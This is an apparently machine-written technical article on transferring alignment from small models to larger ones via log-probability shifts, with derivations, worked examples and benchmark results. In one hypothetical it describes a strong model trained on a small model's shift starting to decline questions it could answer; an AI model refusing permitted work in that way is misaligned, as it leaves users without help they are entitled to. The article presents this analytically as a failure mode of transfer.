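# Training strong language models on implicit rewards taken from small aligned models

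## How a change in a small model's probabilities becomes a reward

Training on implicit rewards from a small model is a way to align a large language model without repeating all of the alignment work at full size. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. Aligning the model means training it further so that it answers as people want, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. A developer can align a small model with little compute, measure how its probabilities changed, and use that change as a reward for training a much larger model.

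The small pair is two checkpoints (saved versions) of the small model, one from before alignment and one from after. The larger model is the strong model. An answer's log-probability shift is the logarithm of its probability under the aligned small model minus the logarithm of its probability under the earlier checkpoint. Researchers call this shift an implicit reward because nobody writes it down as a scoring rule.

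### The stages of training and what they cost

Pretraining first adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that each next token becomes more probable. The resulting model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training it on a far smaller, curated set of good answers.

In preference training, people or models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

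Reinforcement learning on verifier rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the current model generates several answers to each problem, the checker scores them, an update makes the better ones more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. Because every update changes the model, the loop needs fresh answers each time, whereas fine-tuning can reuse the same fixed data.

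This generation is slow because a model produces text one token at a time. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which it took roughly 70% to over 90% of a training step's time. In their own tests, with shorter answers, it took 49%, rising to 58% for longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute for larger models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the resources used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. The preference and reinforcement learning stages of the reasoning version took about 10,000 GPU-hours for the model with 7 billion parameters and about 97,000 for the one with 32 billion. Generating answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the larger model's energy in those stages. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement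 learning step on DeepSeek-V3.2, a still larger model, took about 50 minutes on 512 accelerators. The *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) report puts the cost of reinforcement learning at 2.6 million dollars for the Pro model and 0.9 million for the smaller Flash.

Pretraining still takes more computing than the reasoning stages. The base shared by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo versions took about 1.1 million GPU-hours, and the reasoning stages added less than a tenth of that. But one base can go through post-training many times, for different purposes and with different rewards. Morrison and colleagues also found that over 91% of the computing in each post-training stage went to experiments, comparisons and failed runs. If most of those trials can be run on a small model, the possible saving is larger than the computing for one final run suggests.

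### From a reward to probabilities, and back

RLHF normally maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a frozen starting checkpoint, called the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could put all its probability on a few high-scoring answers, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

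Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, q(y) the probability under the model in training, r(y) the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Training maximizes this sum over all possible answers:

Σ q(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work out the best possible q step by step. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

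Σ q(y) · [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm, that of q(y) divided by p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Those products do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum, and divide each of them by it:

Q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Now Q is a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimize has become the KL divergence of q from Q, minus log Z. Training cannot affect Z, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is Q: the reference model, with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β and then rescaled. Taking logarithms gives the identity on which everything else depends:

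log( Q(y) / p(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z

The left side is the log-probability shift, which anyone with both checkpoints can compute. The right side is the reward divided by β, minus a number that is the same for every answer to that prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimum, because the extra factor appears in every product and in their sum, and so cancels. Because of the constant, though, a negative shift does not show that an answer is bad, and shifts for different prompts are not comparable. Only differences between the shifts of answers to the same prompt carry information about the reward.

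The scale is more troublesome because nobody can recover β or the size of the original reward from the two checkpoints, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Whoever uses the shift has to choose a strength coefficient, which sets how far the strong model should follow it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on the identity, runs it in the other direction. They assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Put the identity in place of each reward and log Z drops out, since both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly, with no separate reward model:

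−log σ( β · [ shift of the preferred answer − shift of the rejected answer ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the shifts are those of the model being trained, measured against its own reference. While DPO uses comparisons to train an aligned model, transfer from a small pair derives a reward from a model that is already aligned, regardless of how it was trained.

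The derivation describes a model at the optimum, but real training stops after a finite number of updates and may not reach it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up to the method of Feng and colleagues, explicitly avoids assuming that reinforcement learning does. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) offers an interpretation that doesn't need this assumption. If the reward is defined as β times the log-ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to those of the checkpoint it started from, the fine-tuned model is exactly the optimum for that reward, provided the starting checkpoint gives each answer some probability. Because this is true by construction, it doesn't show whether the reward is the one the trainers intended. For example, if alignment mostly made a small model wordier, the reward derived from it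 mostly favors wordiness.

### Splitting the shift into tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum for both the aligned and the earlier checkpoint, so an answer's shift is the sum of its tokens' shifts. For example, an answer of three tokens with shifts of +0.9, −0.1 and +0.2 has a shift of +1.0.

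The sum is useful because a verifier usually gives one score at the end of a long solution and doesn't show which steps earned it, whereas the small pair supplies a number at every token. Computing those numbers takes only one pass of each small checkpoint over the finished text. The sum is exact, but using each token's shift as the full reward for that token is an approximation, since it ignores how the token affects the rest of the answer. Feng and colleagues use this approximation in training, and Mitchell and colleagues use a similar one when they generate text.

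### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before alignment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small model after alignment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, after to before | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Log-probability shift | −0.92 | 0 | +0.92 |
| Strong model at the start | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Strong model, times the ratio | 0.107 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
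| Strong model, times the ratio squared | 0.027 | 0.278 | 0.695 |

With β equal to 1, training on rewards of 0, 0.92 and 1.83 would change the small model's probabilities exactly from the first row to the second. Each shift is the corresponding reward minus 0.92, which is log Z. The shifts preserve the differences between the rewards but not their absolute values, so B has a shift of zero even though its reward was positive.

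The strong model is then trained with the shift as the reward r and its own starting checkpoint as the reference. By the same derivation, the new optimum is proportional to the strong model's starting probability times the small pair's ratio raised to the power of one over the strength coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the products are 0.12, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 1.12, gives the sixth row. The strong model started with much more probability on B, so B and C end up equally likely even though C is clearly the most likely under the aligned small model.

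A coefficient of 0.5 squares the ratio, which raises C's probability to 0.695, above the 0.5 that the aligned small model gives it. A strong model can therefore move further in the direction of the alignment than the small model did, but any error in the shift also grows.

### How this differs from copying the small model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) made the supervision of stronger models by weaker ones a research topic of its own. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the paper used a small model as a stand-in for them. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a strong model on those imperfect labels. The strong model regularly outperformed its supervisor. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically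 recovered about half of the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% with an added loss term that favoured the strong model's own confident predictions. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment, strong models usually recovered only about 10%. They also picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes. Two years later, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) described such methods as still far from recovering a strong model's full capabilities, and proposed leaving out weak labels that might be harmful.

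Training on the small model's labels teaches the strong model to copy its answers, including its mistakes, whereas the shift leaves out whatever the small model already favoured before alignment. On-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, is also a form of copying. *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that, at the start of training, the copying signal is the shift plus an unwanted second term, the mismatch between the small model before alignment and the strong model. In the example above, copying the aligned small model would push B down from 0.5 to 0.3. Alignment did not change B's probability in the small model, so that push comes entirely from the mismatch. If alignment had changed nothing, the shift would be zero everywhere and the strong model would stay the same, but copying would still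 move it towards the small model's original probabilities.

Feng and colleagues observed the damage in R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A smaller model scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Distilling the smaller model into R1-Distill-7B lowered the larger model's score to about 50%, while training it on the smaller model's shift raised its score. The shift can still contain the small model's faults after the subtraction, because reinforcement learning can teach a small model something wrong or something useful only to a model of that size.

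### Where the methods came from

Mitchell and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning in October 2023. It applies the shift while the large model generates text, without changing that model's parameters. In their main example, they take the difference in log-probabilities between the chat and base versions of Llama-2 7B and add it to the log-probabilities of the 70B base model. A year later, *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced WSPO, which uses the shift in training. It fits the strong model's own change to that of the small pair on a fixed set of answers.

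In July 2026, Feng and colleagues published Direct-OPD, Fu and colleagues published Proxy OPD, and Heo, Hwang and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab published *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, which takes its signal from the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. All three methods score text that the model being trained produces. Fu and colleagues list the other two as concurrent work and say they developed Proxy OPD independently. Mitchell and Zhu and their colleagues had looked largely at helpfulness, factual accuracy and dialogue, whereas the 2026 methods drew most of their evidence from mathematics and code, where a verifier can check whether an answer is right. Good results in mathematics and code are weaker evidence about human preferences or safety.

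By the autumn, several papers had extended the idea. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) multiplies by the same ratio in flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise, and finds that the ratio is meaningful only where the models' likely outputs overlap. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) combines the changes of several teachers in one model. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests whether the two small checkpoints must come from before and after training, or whether any pair of a better and a worse model would work. With Qwen3-8B as the strong model, pairs that differed only in size gave much smaller gains than a pair that differed by reinforcement learning, even though the larger model in each size-only pair was better than the smaller one.

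## Which effects of alignment can be expected to carry over

A pair of small models, one aligned and one not, can teach a strong model only what alignment changed in the small one. A developer therefore has to judge first whether a small model can learn the wanted change and a larger one can use it. People who are optimistic about this often start from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that alignment mostly changes style and format, while knowledge and ability come from pretraining.

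### One hypothesis, three claims

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the hypothesis, with the corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough if alignment is largely about style. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial models, and judged them as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that the evidence included no benchmark tests and that the corollary is false.

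The name "superficial alignment hypothesis" now covers at least three claims: that a few examples suffice, that alignment changes few tokens, and that it adds no new knowledge or ability. Any of them can be true without the others, and they have different consequences for transfer.

If a few examples are enough to teach a behaviour, a developer can probably fine-tune the strong model on them directly. The claim that a few examples are enough therefore weakens the case for transfer about as much as it supports it. Using a pair of small models would still save money when the expense comes from reinforcement learning or repeated trials.

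If alignment changes few tokens, the log-probability shift should be small over most of an answer, and training on it should leave most of the strong model's predictions unchanged. That limits the damage a small model can do. But a larger model may need to change in different places, or towards different words.

The claim about knowledge gives more reason to expect transfer. If the small model only learned to choose among things it could already do, a larger model pretrained on similar text can probably do them too. But the small model's choices may not suit the larger one.

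### How many tokens change, and how much they matter

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside its top three were often greetings, transitions and words of caution or refusal, such as "However" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed. Two other pairs of base and aligned models gave similar results. The differences were largest at the start of an answer.

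However, ranks are a coarser measure than the shift. A token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 stays in first place, so this method counts no change, although the shift is +0.59. The base model is also given text generated by the aligned model, so its predictions benefit from every earlier choice. The models in all three pairs had about 7 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show whether larger models change in the same way.

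Reinforcement learning on verifier rewards also changes few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B's full next-token distributions before and after this kind of training. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under a more restrictive one. Where they differed, probability mostly moved among tokens that were already likely under the base model. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so post-training does not always produce such sparse changes.

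Replacing a few tokens can still change a whole answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but wherever its top choice of token differed from that of its reinforcement-learned version, they used the latter's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the reinforcement-learned model, and the average answer nearly doubled in length.

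Forcing the base model to begin with the stock opening "Alright" recovered 35% of this gain. The later substitutions added another 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, and simple rules could not replace them. When the researchers forced the word "Wait" wherever the base model started a new heading after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement added only 1.5 points beyond the opening's gain. The benefit of the later substitutions depended on choosing the right word at the right point in each solution. Both models were the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a smaller pair of models could make those choices for a stronger model's text.

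### Attempts to measure what is superficial

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

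Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples instead. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%. A developer who tests transfer only by judge preference could easily mistake a change in tone for a gain in ability.

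In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 100 news events from after the base model's knowledge cutoff, then asked questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model that had first practised multi-step reasoning on older material answered 55% correctly, compared with 37% for one that had not. The practice contained none of the news, so the gain came from a better ability to absorb and use new facts. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which limits what they show about RLHF.

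In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment. They froze a base Llama-2 model except for its final layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. They reasoned that this layer can restyle an answer but cannot change how the model relates tokens to one another. The modified model reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on harmful and toxic prompts, but on average only 58% of the improvement on GSM8K and 78% on a test of truthfulness. In one example, it set out its solution step by step, much as the chat version did, but incorrectly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

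Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to draw the line at the final layer, and found that training it alone was an inefficient way to adapt a model. They measure the information that adaptation needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with parameters θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

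The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. A short prompt, a compressed set of training examples and a small set of added parameters all count as programs, so earlier arguments for the hypothesis can be compared on one scale. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the unadapted models tested scored above 29.6%.

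Under this definition, the results of Raghavendra and colleagues no longer refute the hypothesis, because a higher score may need a longer program. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. These lengths are upper bounds, since no procedure can compute the true minimum. Each length also applies to only one model, and a short program that adapts a small model may not work on a large one.

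### The argument for transfer, premise by premise

The route from the hypothesis to transfer between sizes can be set out as follows.

1. Alignment mainly teaches a model when to use knowledge and abilities that it already has.
2. The small pair's log-probability shift captures that lesson without too many of the small model's own faults.
3. The strong model already has the knowledge and abilities in question.
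4. On text that the strong model writes, the shift points roughly where direct alignment would have moved the strong model.
5. Training the strong model on the shift therefore has roughly the same effect as aligning it directly.

Most of the dispute over the hypothesis concerns premise 1, but transfer doesn't strictly depend on it. Even if alignment teaches a small model something new, the resulting shift could still help a larger model that already learned it in pretraining. Transfer could also fail when alignment adds nothing new to either model. For example, if a small model learns to decline difficult questions because it usually gets them wrong, a strong model trained on that shift would start declining questions it can answer.

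Premise 4, the weakest of the five, does not hold in that example. Every version of the hypothesis compares a model with its own earlier state, and none gives a reason to think that two models of different sizes need the same change.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *RAST*. They used Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes, each with a version trained by reinforcement learning. As in emulated fine-tuning, they took the shift between the two versions of a smaller model and applied it to a larger base model during generation. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

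| Strong model | Small pair | Base accuracy | With the shift | After its own reinforcement learning | Share of that gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 68.6% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 95% |
| 32B | 7B | 68.6% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 82% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 68.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% | 40% |
| 14B | 7B | 63.8% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 94% |

The 1.5B row probably understates what a pair of that size can do, because the 1.5B model was trained with a different prompt format. Even without that row, the shift recovers less of the gain as the size gap between the models grows. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B shift recovered 84% of the gain in the 14B model but 63% in the 32B model. On AIME 2024, even the 14B shift recovered only 62% of the 32B model's gain.

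Ouyang and colleagues also compared the shifts in models of different sizes, token by token, on 50 solutions. They treated each shift as a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary, and measured how closely the directions of two vectors matched. The closer the match, the more of the gain carried over. So premise 4 holds to varying degrees, at least for mathematics. The Qwen results are also a favourable case, since the models in each comparison came from one family.

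### Tone, refusals and reasoning

Tone and format most easily meet the premises for transfer. Style mistakes disappear after about 100 fine-tuning examples, and any competent base model has already seen the formats. Lin and colleagues also found that the words alignment frequently changed were similar in the Llama-2 and Mistral pairs they examined. In *Nudging* (2024), a small aligned model steers a large base model by supplying about 10% of the output tokens, at points where the large model is uncertain. But transfer saves the least effort on style, because direct fine-tuning needs so few examples. Zhu and colleagues got only a small gain from the shift between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

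The wording of refusals is easy to teach, as the final-layer experiment of Chen and colleagues suggests, but deciding when to refuse can require understanding what a request is for. The LIMA training set contained 13 examples of partial or full refusal, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to fail when the malicious purpose was only implied. If a small model misses such a purpose, its implicit reward favors refusal weakly or not at all, even if the strong model understands the request well enough to carry it out.

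*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training can have its effect mostly in the first few tokens, in which case a shift would also act mostly on those tokens. Even within one model, refusals in chat don't reliably carry over to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) pairs harmful chat requests with matching tasks that give the model tools. Under the paper's stress condition, between 10% and 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. A small pair aligned only on conversations therefore gives little reason to expect safe behaviour from a strong model that acts through tools.

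The best direct evidence is for the transfer of reasoning gained by reinforcement learning, which is surprising if only superficial changes should transfer. This evidence includes the results of Ouyang and colleagues and those of Feng and colleagues, who succeeded with R1-Distill-7B and then with Qwen3-4B, which also outscored the small model before training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, although it studies transfer between tasks. In its simplified theory, as the KL penalty becomes very weak, reinforcement learning removes some strategies and leaves the model's relative preferences among the rest unchanged. Suppose a small model uses case-by-case enumeration with probability 0.5, algebra with 0.3 and guessing with 0.2, and training eliminates guessing. The other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375, each 1.25 times its earlier value. Applying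 the same ratios to a strong model that started at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would give 0.25 and 0.75, so it would keep its own preference for algebra. But if training eliminated a strategy only because the small model made too many errors in carrying it out, the strong model would lose a method that it could have used well.

### Whether transferred reasoning counts against the hypothesis

If reinforcement learning on verifier rewards counts as alignment, successful transfer of reasoning is evidence that alignment teaches more than format. A stock opening accounted for about a third of the gain that Zhang and colleagues studied, and most of the rest came from choices later in the solution.

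It is weaker evidence against the claim that such training adds no new ability. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation from another model can teach new ones. Steering the base model at only 5% to 12% of tokens recovered most of the difference between it and the models trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this view. With 256 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 61.4%.

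*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning strengthens simple steps a model can already perform until the model can combine them into solutions it previously lacked. Sampling a model many times can't fully settle the question, because no finite number of samples shows everything the model can produce.

Transfer is compatible with both accounts, because the small and the strong model may have started with different abilities. The small model might learn a skill through training that the strong model already had from pretraining but rarely used. Venhoff and colleagues found something similar with distillation. Larger base models could reproduce more of the distilled models' reasoning with their own mechanisms, which suggests that, because of their size, they already had part of what smaller models had to learn.

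Successful transfer also does not show that the adaptation was superficial in the sense of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Their measure is based on program length, and the two small models would count as part of the program. Two 7-billion-parameter checkpoints stored at 16 bits per parameter take up more than 200 billion bits, about 50 million times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K.

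## Applying the shift while the strong model generates

A developer can use a small pair's shift without training the strong model at all, by correcting its next-token probabilities while it generates text. Ouyang and colleagues ran their transfer experiments this way. Each new token takes five steps:

1. Give the prompt and the text so far to the strong model and to both small checkpoints.
2. Use the two small checkpoints to compute the log-probability shift of every token in the vocabulary.
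3. Divide these shifts by the strength coefficient and add them to the strong model's log-probabilities.
4. Exponentiate the results and rescale them so that they add up to one.
5. Sample a token from this distribution, append it to the text and start again.

Papers on this method usually report a multiplier, which is one over the strength coefficient, so a larger multiplier means a stronger correction. The addition in step 3 requires all three models to share a vocabulary, although workarounds exist.

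Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the procedure by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two cities. The small aligned model has learned to answer with a place but can't identify the correct city. The ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the base model's is therefore higher for places than for years, and the large base model supplies the correct city.

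### Results with chat models

Mitchell and colleagues designed emulated fine-tuning partly to learn what a model gains from each stage of training. Since the formula can combine pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another, they could scale up either stage alone. They used three model families: Llama-1 (with Vicuna as its fine-tuned version), Llama-2, and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones had between 33 and 180 billion.

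GPT-4 judged the answers to everyday requests and to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy. A large base model with a small pair's shift closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one. Scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. A small pair will therefore probably pass on only part of what makes a large chat model helpful, even when the strong model has all the relevant knowledge.

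Three months later, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) published essentially the same formula under the name proxy tuning, in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, and tested it on standard benchmarks. With a 7B Llama-2 pair, the shift closed on average 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model, but results varied widely between tests. It removed all toxic output and closed 97% of the gap in following open-ended instructions. On GSM8K word problems it closed only about half of the gap, raising accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat model.

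On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the corrected 70B model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage knowledge that a correction during generation leaves intact.

Programming exposed a different weakness. They took the shift from a 7B model specialized in code and applied it to general models of 13B and 70B. In three of four comparisons, the combination did worse than the 7B specialist alone. Rearranging the formula suggests why:

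strong base + (small specialist − small base) = small specialist + (strong base − small base)

The right-hand side is the specialist plus whatever a larger general model adds. If general pretraining adds little to a specialist's skill, the developer pays to run a large model for little benefit.

### Results with reasoning models

Those scores come from models that are now several generations old. More recent experiments test whether the method can transfer long reasoning, in which a model tries alternatives, checks its steps and revisits mistakes. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applies the shift of a 1.5B reasoning model to Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason at length by itself. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, in percent. The last column is for a 32B model trained directly on 800,000 reasoning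 examples.

| Test | 1.5B reasoning model | 32B model | 32B with the shift | 32B trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

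The combination beat both of its parts on every test, but recovered only 30% of the gain from direct training. On AIME 2025 the 1.5B model would have done almost as well alone, with a small fraction of the compute. All answers had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which probably lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

The same paper also applied a shift obtained through reinforcement learning to a strong model that already reasoned well. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.2% to 30.0%. Applying the resulting shift raised the 32B model's score from 45.8% to 47.5%, or about four more correct answers in 240 attempts, and its AIME 2025 score by 2.9 points. These gains are small, and this case most resembles the intended use, where the strong model is better than the small one from the start.

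Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results by first adapting the small reasoning model to the strong one. They collected problems that only one of the two models solved, and used DPO to train the small model to prefer the correct solution, whichever model it came from. The average gain over the uncorrected 32B model rose from 21.5% to 24.2%. The programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, perhaps because all the training problems were mathematical. This adaptation takes little compute, but it is specific to one strong model.

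Ouyang and colleagues got less even results outside the Qwen mathematics tests. An 8B shift raised Llama-3.1-70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. In programming, a 7B shift raised a 14B model's average score from 62.1% to 66.5%.

They also checked how closely the corrected 32B model followed a version trained directly by reinforcement learning. Given the trained version's text, the base model's top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time, and the correction raised this to 96.4%. The correction removed only about a quarter of the disagreements, so its accuracy gains do not require matching the directly trained model token by token. *ProxyThinker*, also from 2025, applies the correction to models that also read images and finds that a small model's self-checking behavior carries over in that setting too.

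### The gap between tokens and whole answers

Correcting one token at a time does not produce the optimum for the implicit reward, which rescales once over all possible answers. The procedure above rescales at every token instead. With a strength coefficient of 1, the exact probability of the next token is proportional to

strong model's probability × small pair's ratio × V

where V looks ahead. It is the average of the small pair's ratio over everything the strong model might generate after that token. Computing it would mean going through every possible continuation, so Mitchell and colleagues leave it out.

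If the strong model were identical to the small model before alignment, V would always equal 1 and the procedure would be exact. The error therefore comes from the difference between the two models.

Suppose an answer can start with X or Y, the strong model gives each a probability of 0.5, and alignment did not change the small model's preference between them. After X comes either a correct step or an error. Alignment changed the small model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 for the correct step and 0.1 for the error, so the ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 1.8 and 0.2. The strong model makes the error 90% of the time after X. After Y, no error is possible, and alignment did not change the small model's probabilities.

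| Answer | Strong model alone | Corrected token by token | Optimum over whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then the correct step | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| X, then the error | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The shift at the first token is zero, so the token-by-token correction still produces X half the time and works against the error only after that. The optimum over whole answers usually doesn't produce X.

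Training does not automatically close this gap. Fu and colleagues show that, for any given preceding text, the best next-token distribution under their training objective is exactly the one the five steps produce. WSPO, by contrast, fits the shifts of whole answers.

### Ranking partial answers

A developer can reduce the problem by scoring longer stretches of text. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small pair to choose among the strong model's outputs without changing the strong model's probabilities. The search keeps several partial answers at a time. The strong model extends each one in several ways by a fixed number of tokens, the small pair computes the shift of every extended answer, and the search keeps those with the highest shifts. It finally returns the complete answer with the highest shift.

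Since the small models only score text that already exists, they can split it into their own tokens. The search therefore needs no shared vocabulary and no access to the strong model's probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues justify ranking unfinished answers by showing that, in theory, the shift of an unfinished answer measures how promising it is. But this result assumes that the aligned small model will finish the answer. In the example above, X and Y have the same shift because the small model would usually continue correctly from X, whereas the strong model would not. The search distinguishes X from Y only if it extends them far enough to include the next step.

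The experiments fit this account. With two 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, a well-tuned token-by-token correction was best at making film reviews positive, where replacing "hate" with "love" may be enough. Search was clearly better at summarizing forum posts, a task that depends on longer stretches of text.

Search also improved chat models that were already much better than the small pair. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, a 7B pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the aligned 7B model's own win rate was only about 10%. However, the search discards most of the text it generates. In the GPT-2 experiments, it kept one of every 16 tokens.

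### One reward model in place of the pair

In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) replace the small pair with a single model that outputs a reward for every possible next token, so generation needs one extra model instead of two. They start from a copy of a small base model. During training, they add the copy's rewards to the frozen base model's log-probabilities, rescale, and apply the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the result, but update only the copy. After training, they add the copy's rewards to the log-probabilities of another base model with the same vocabulary.

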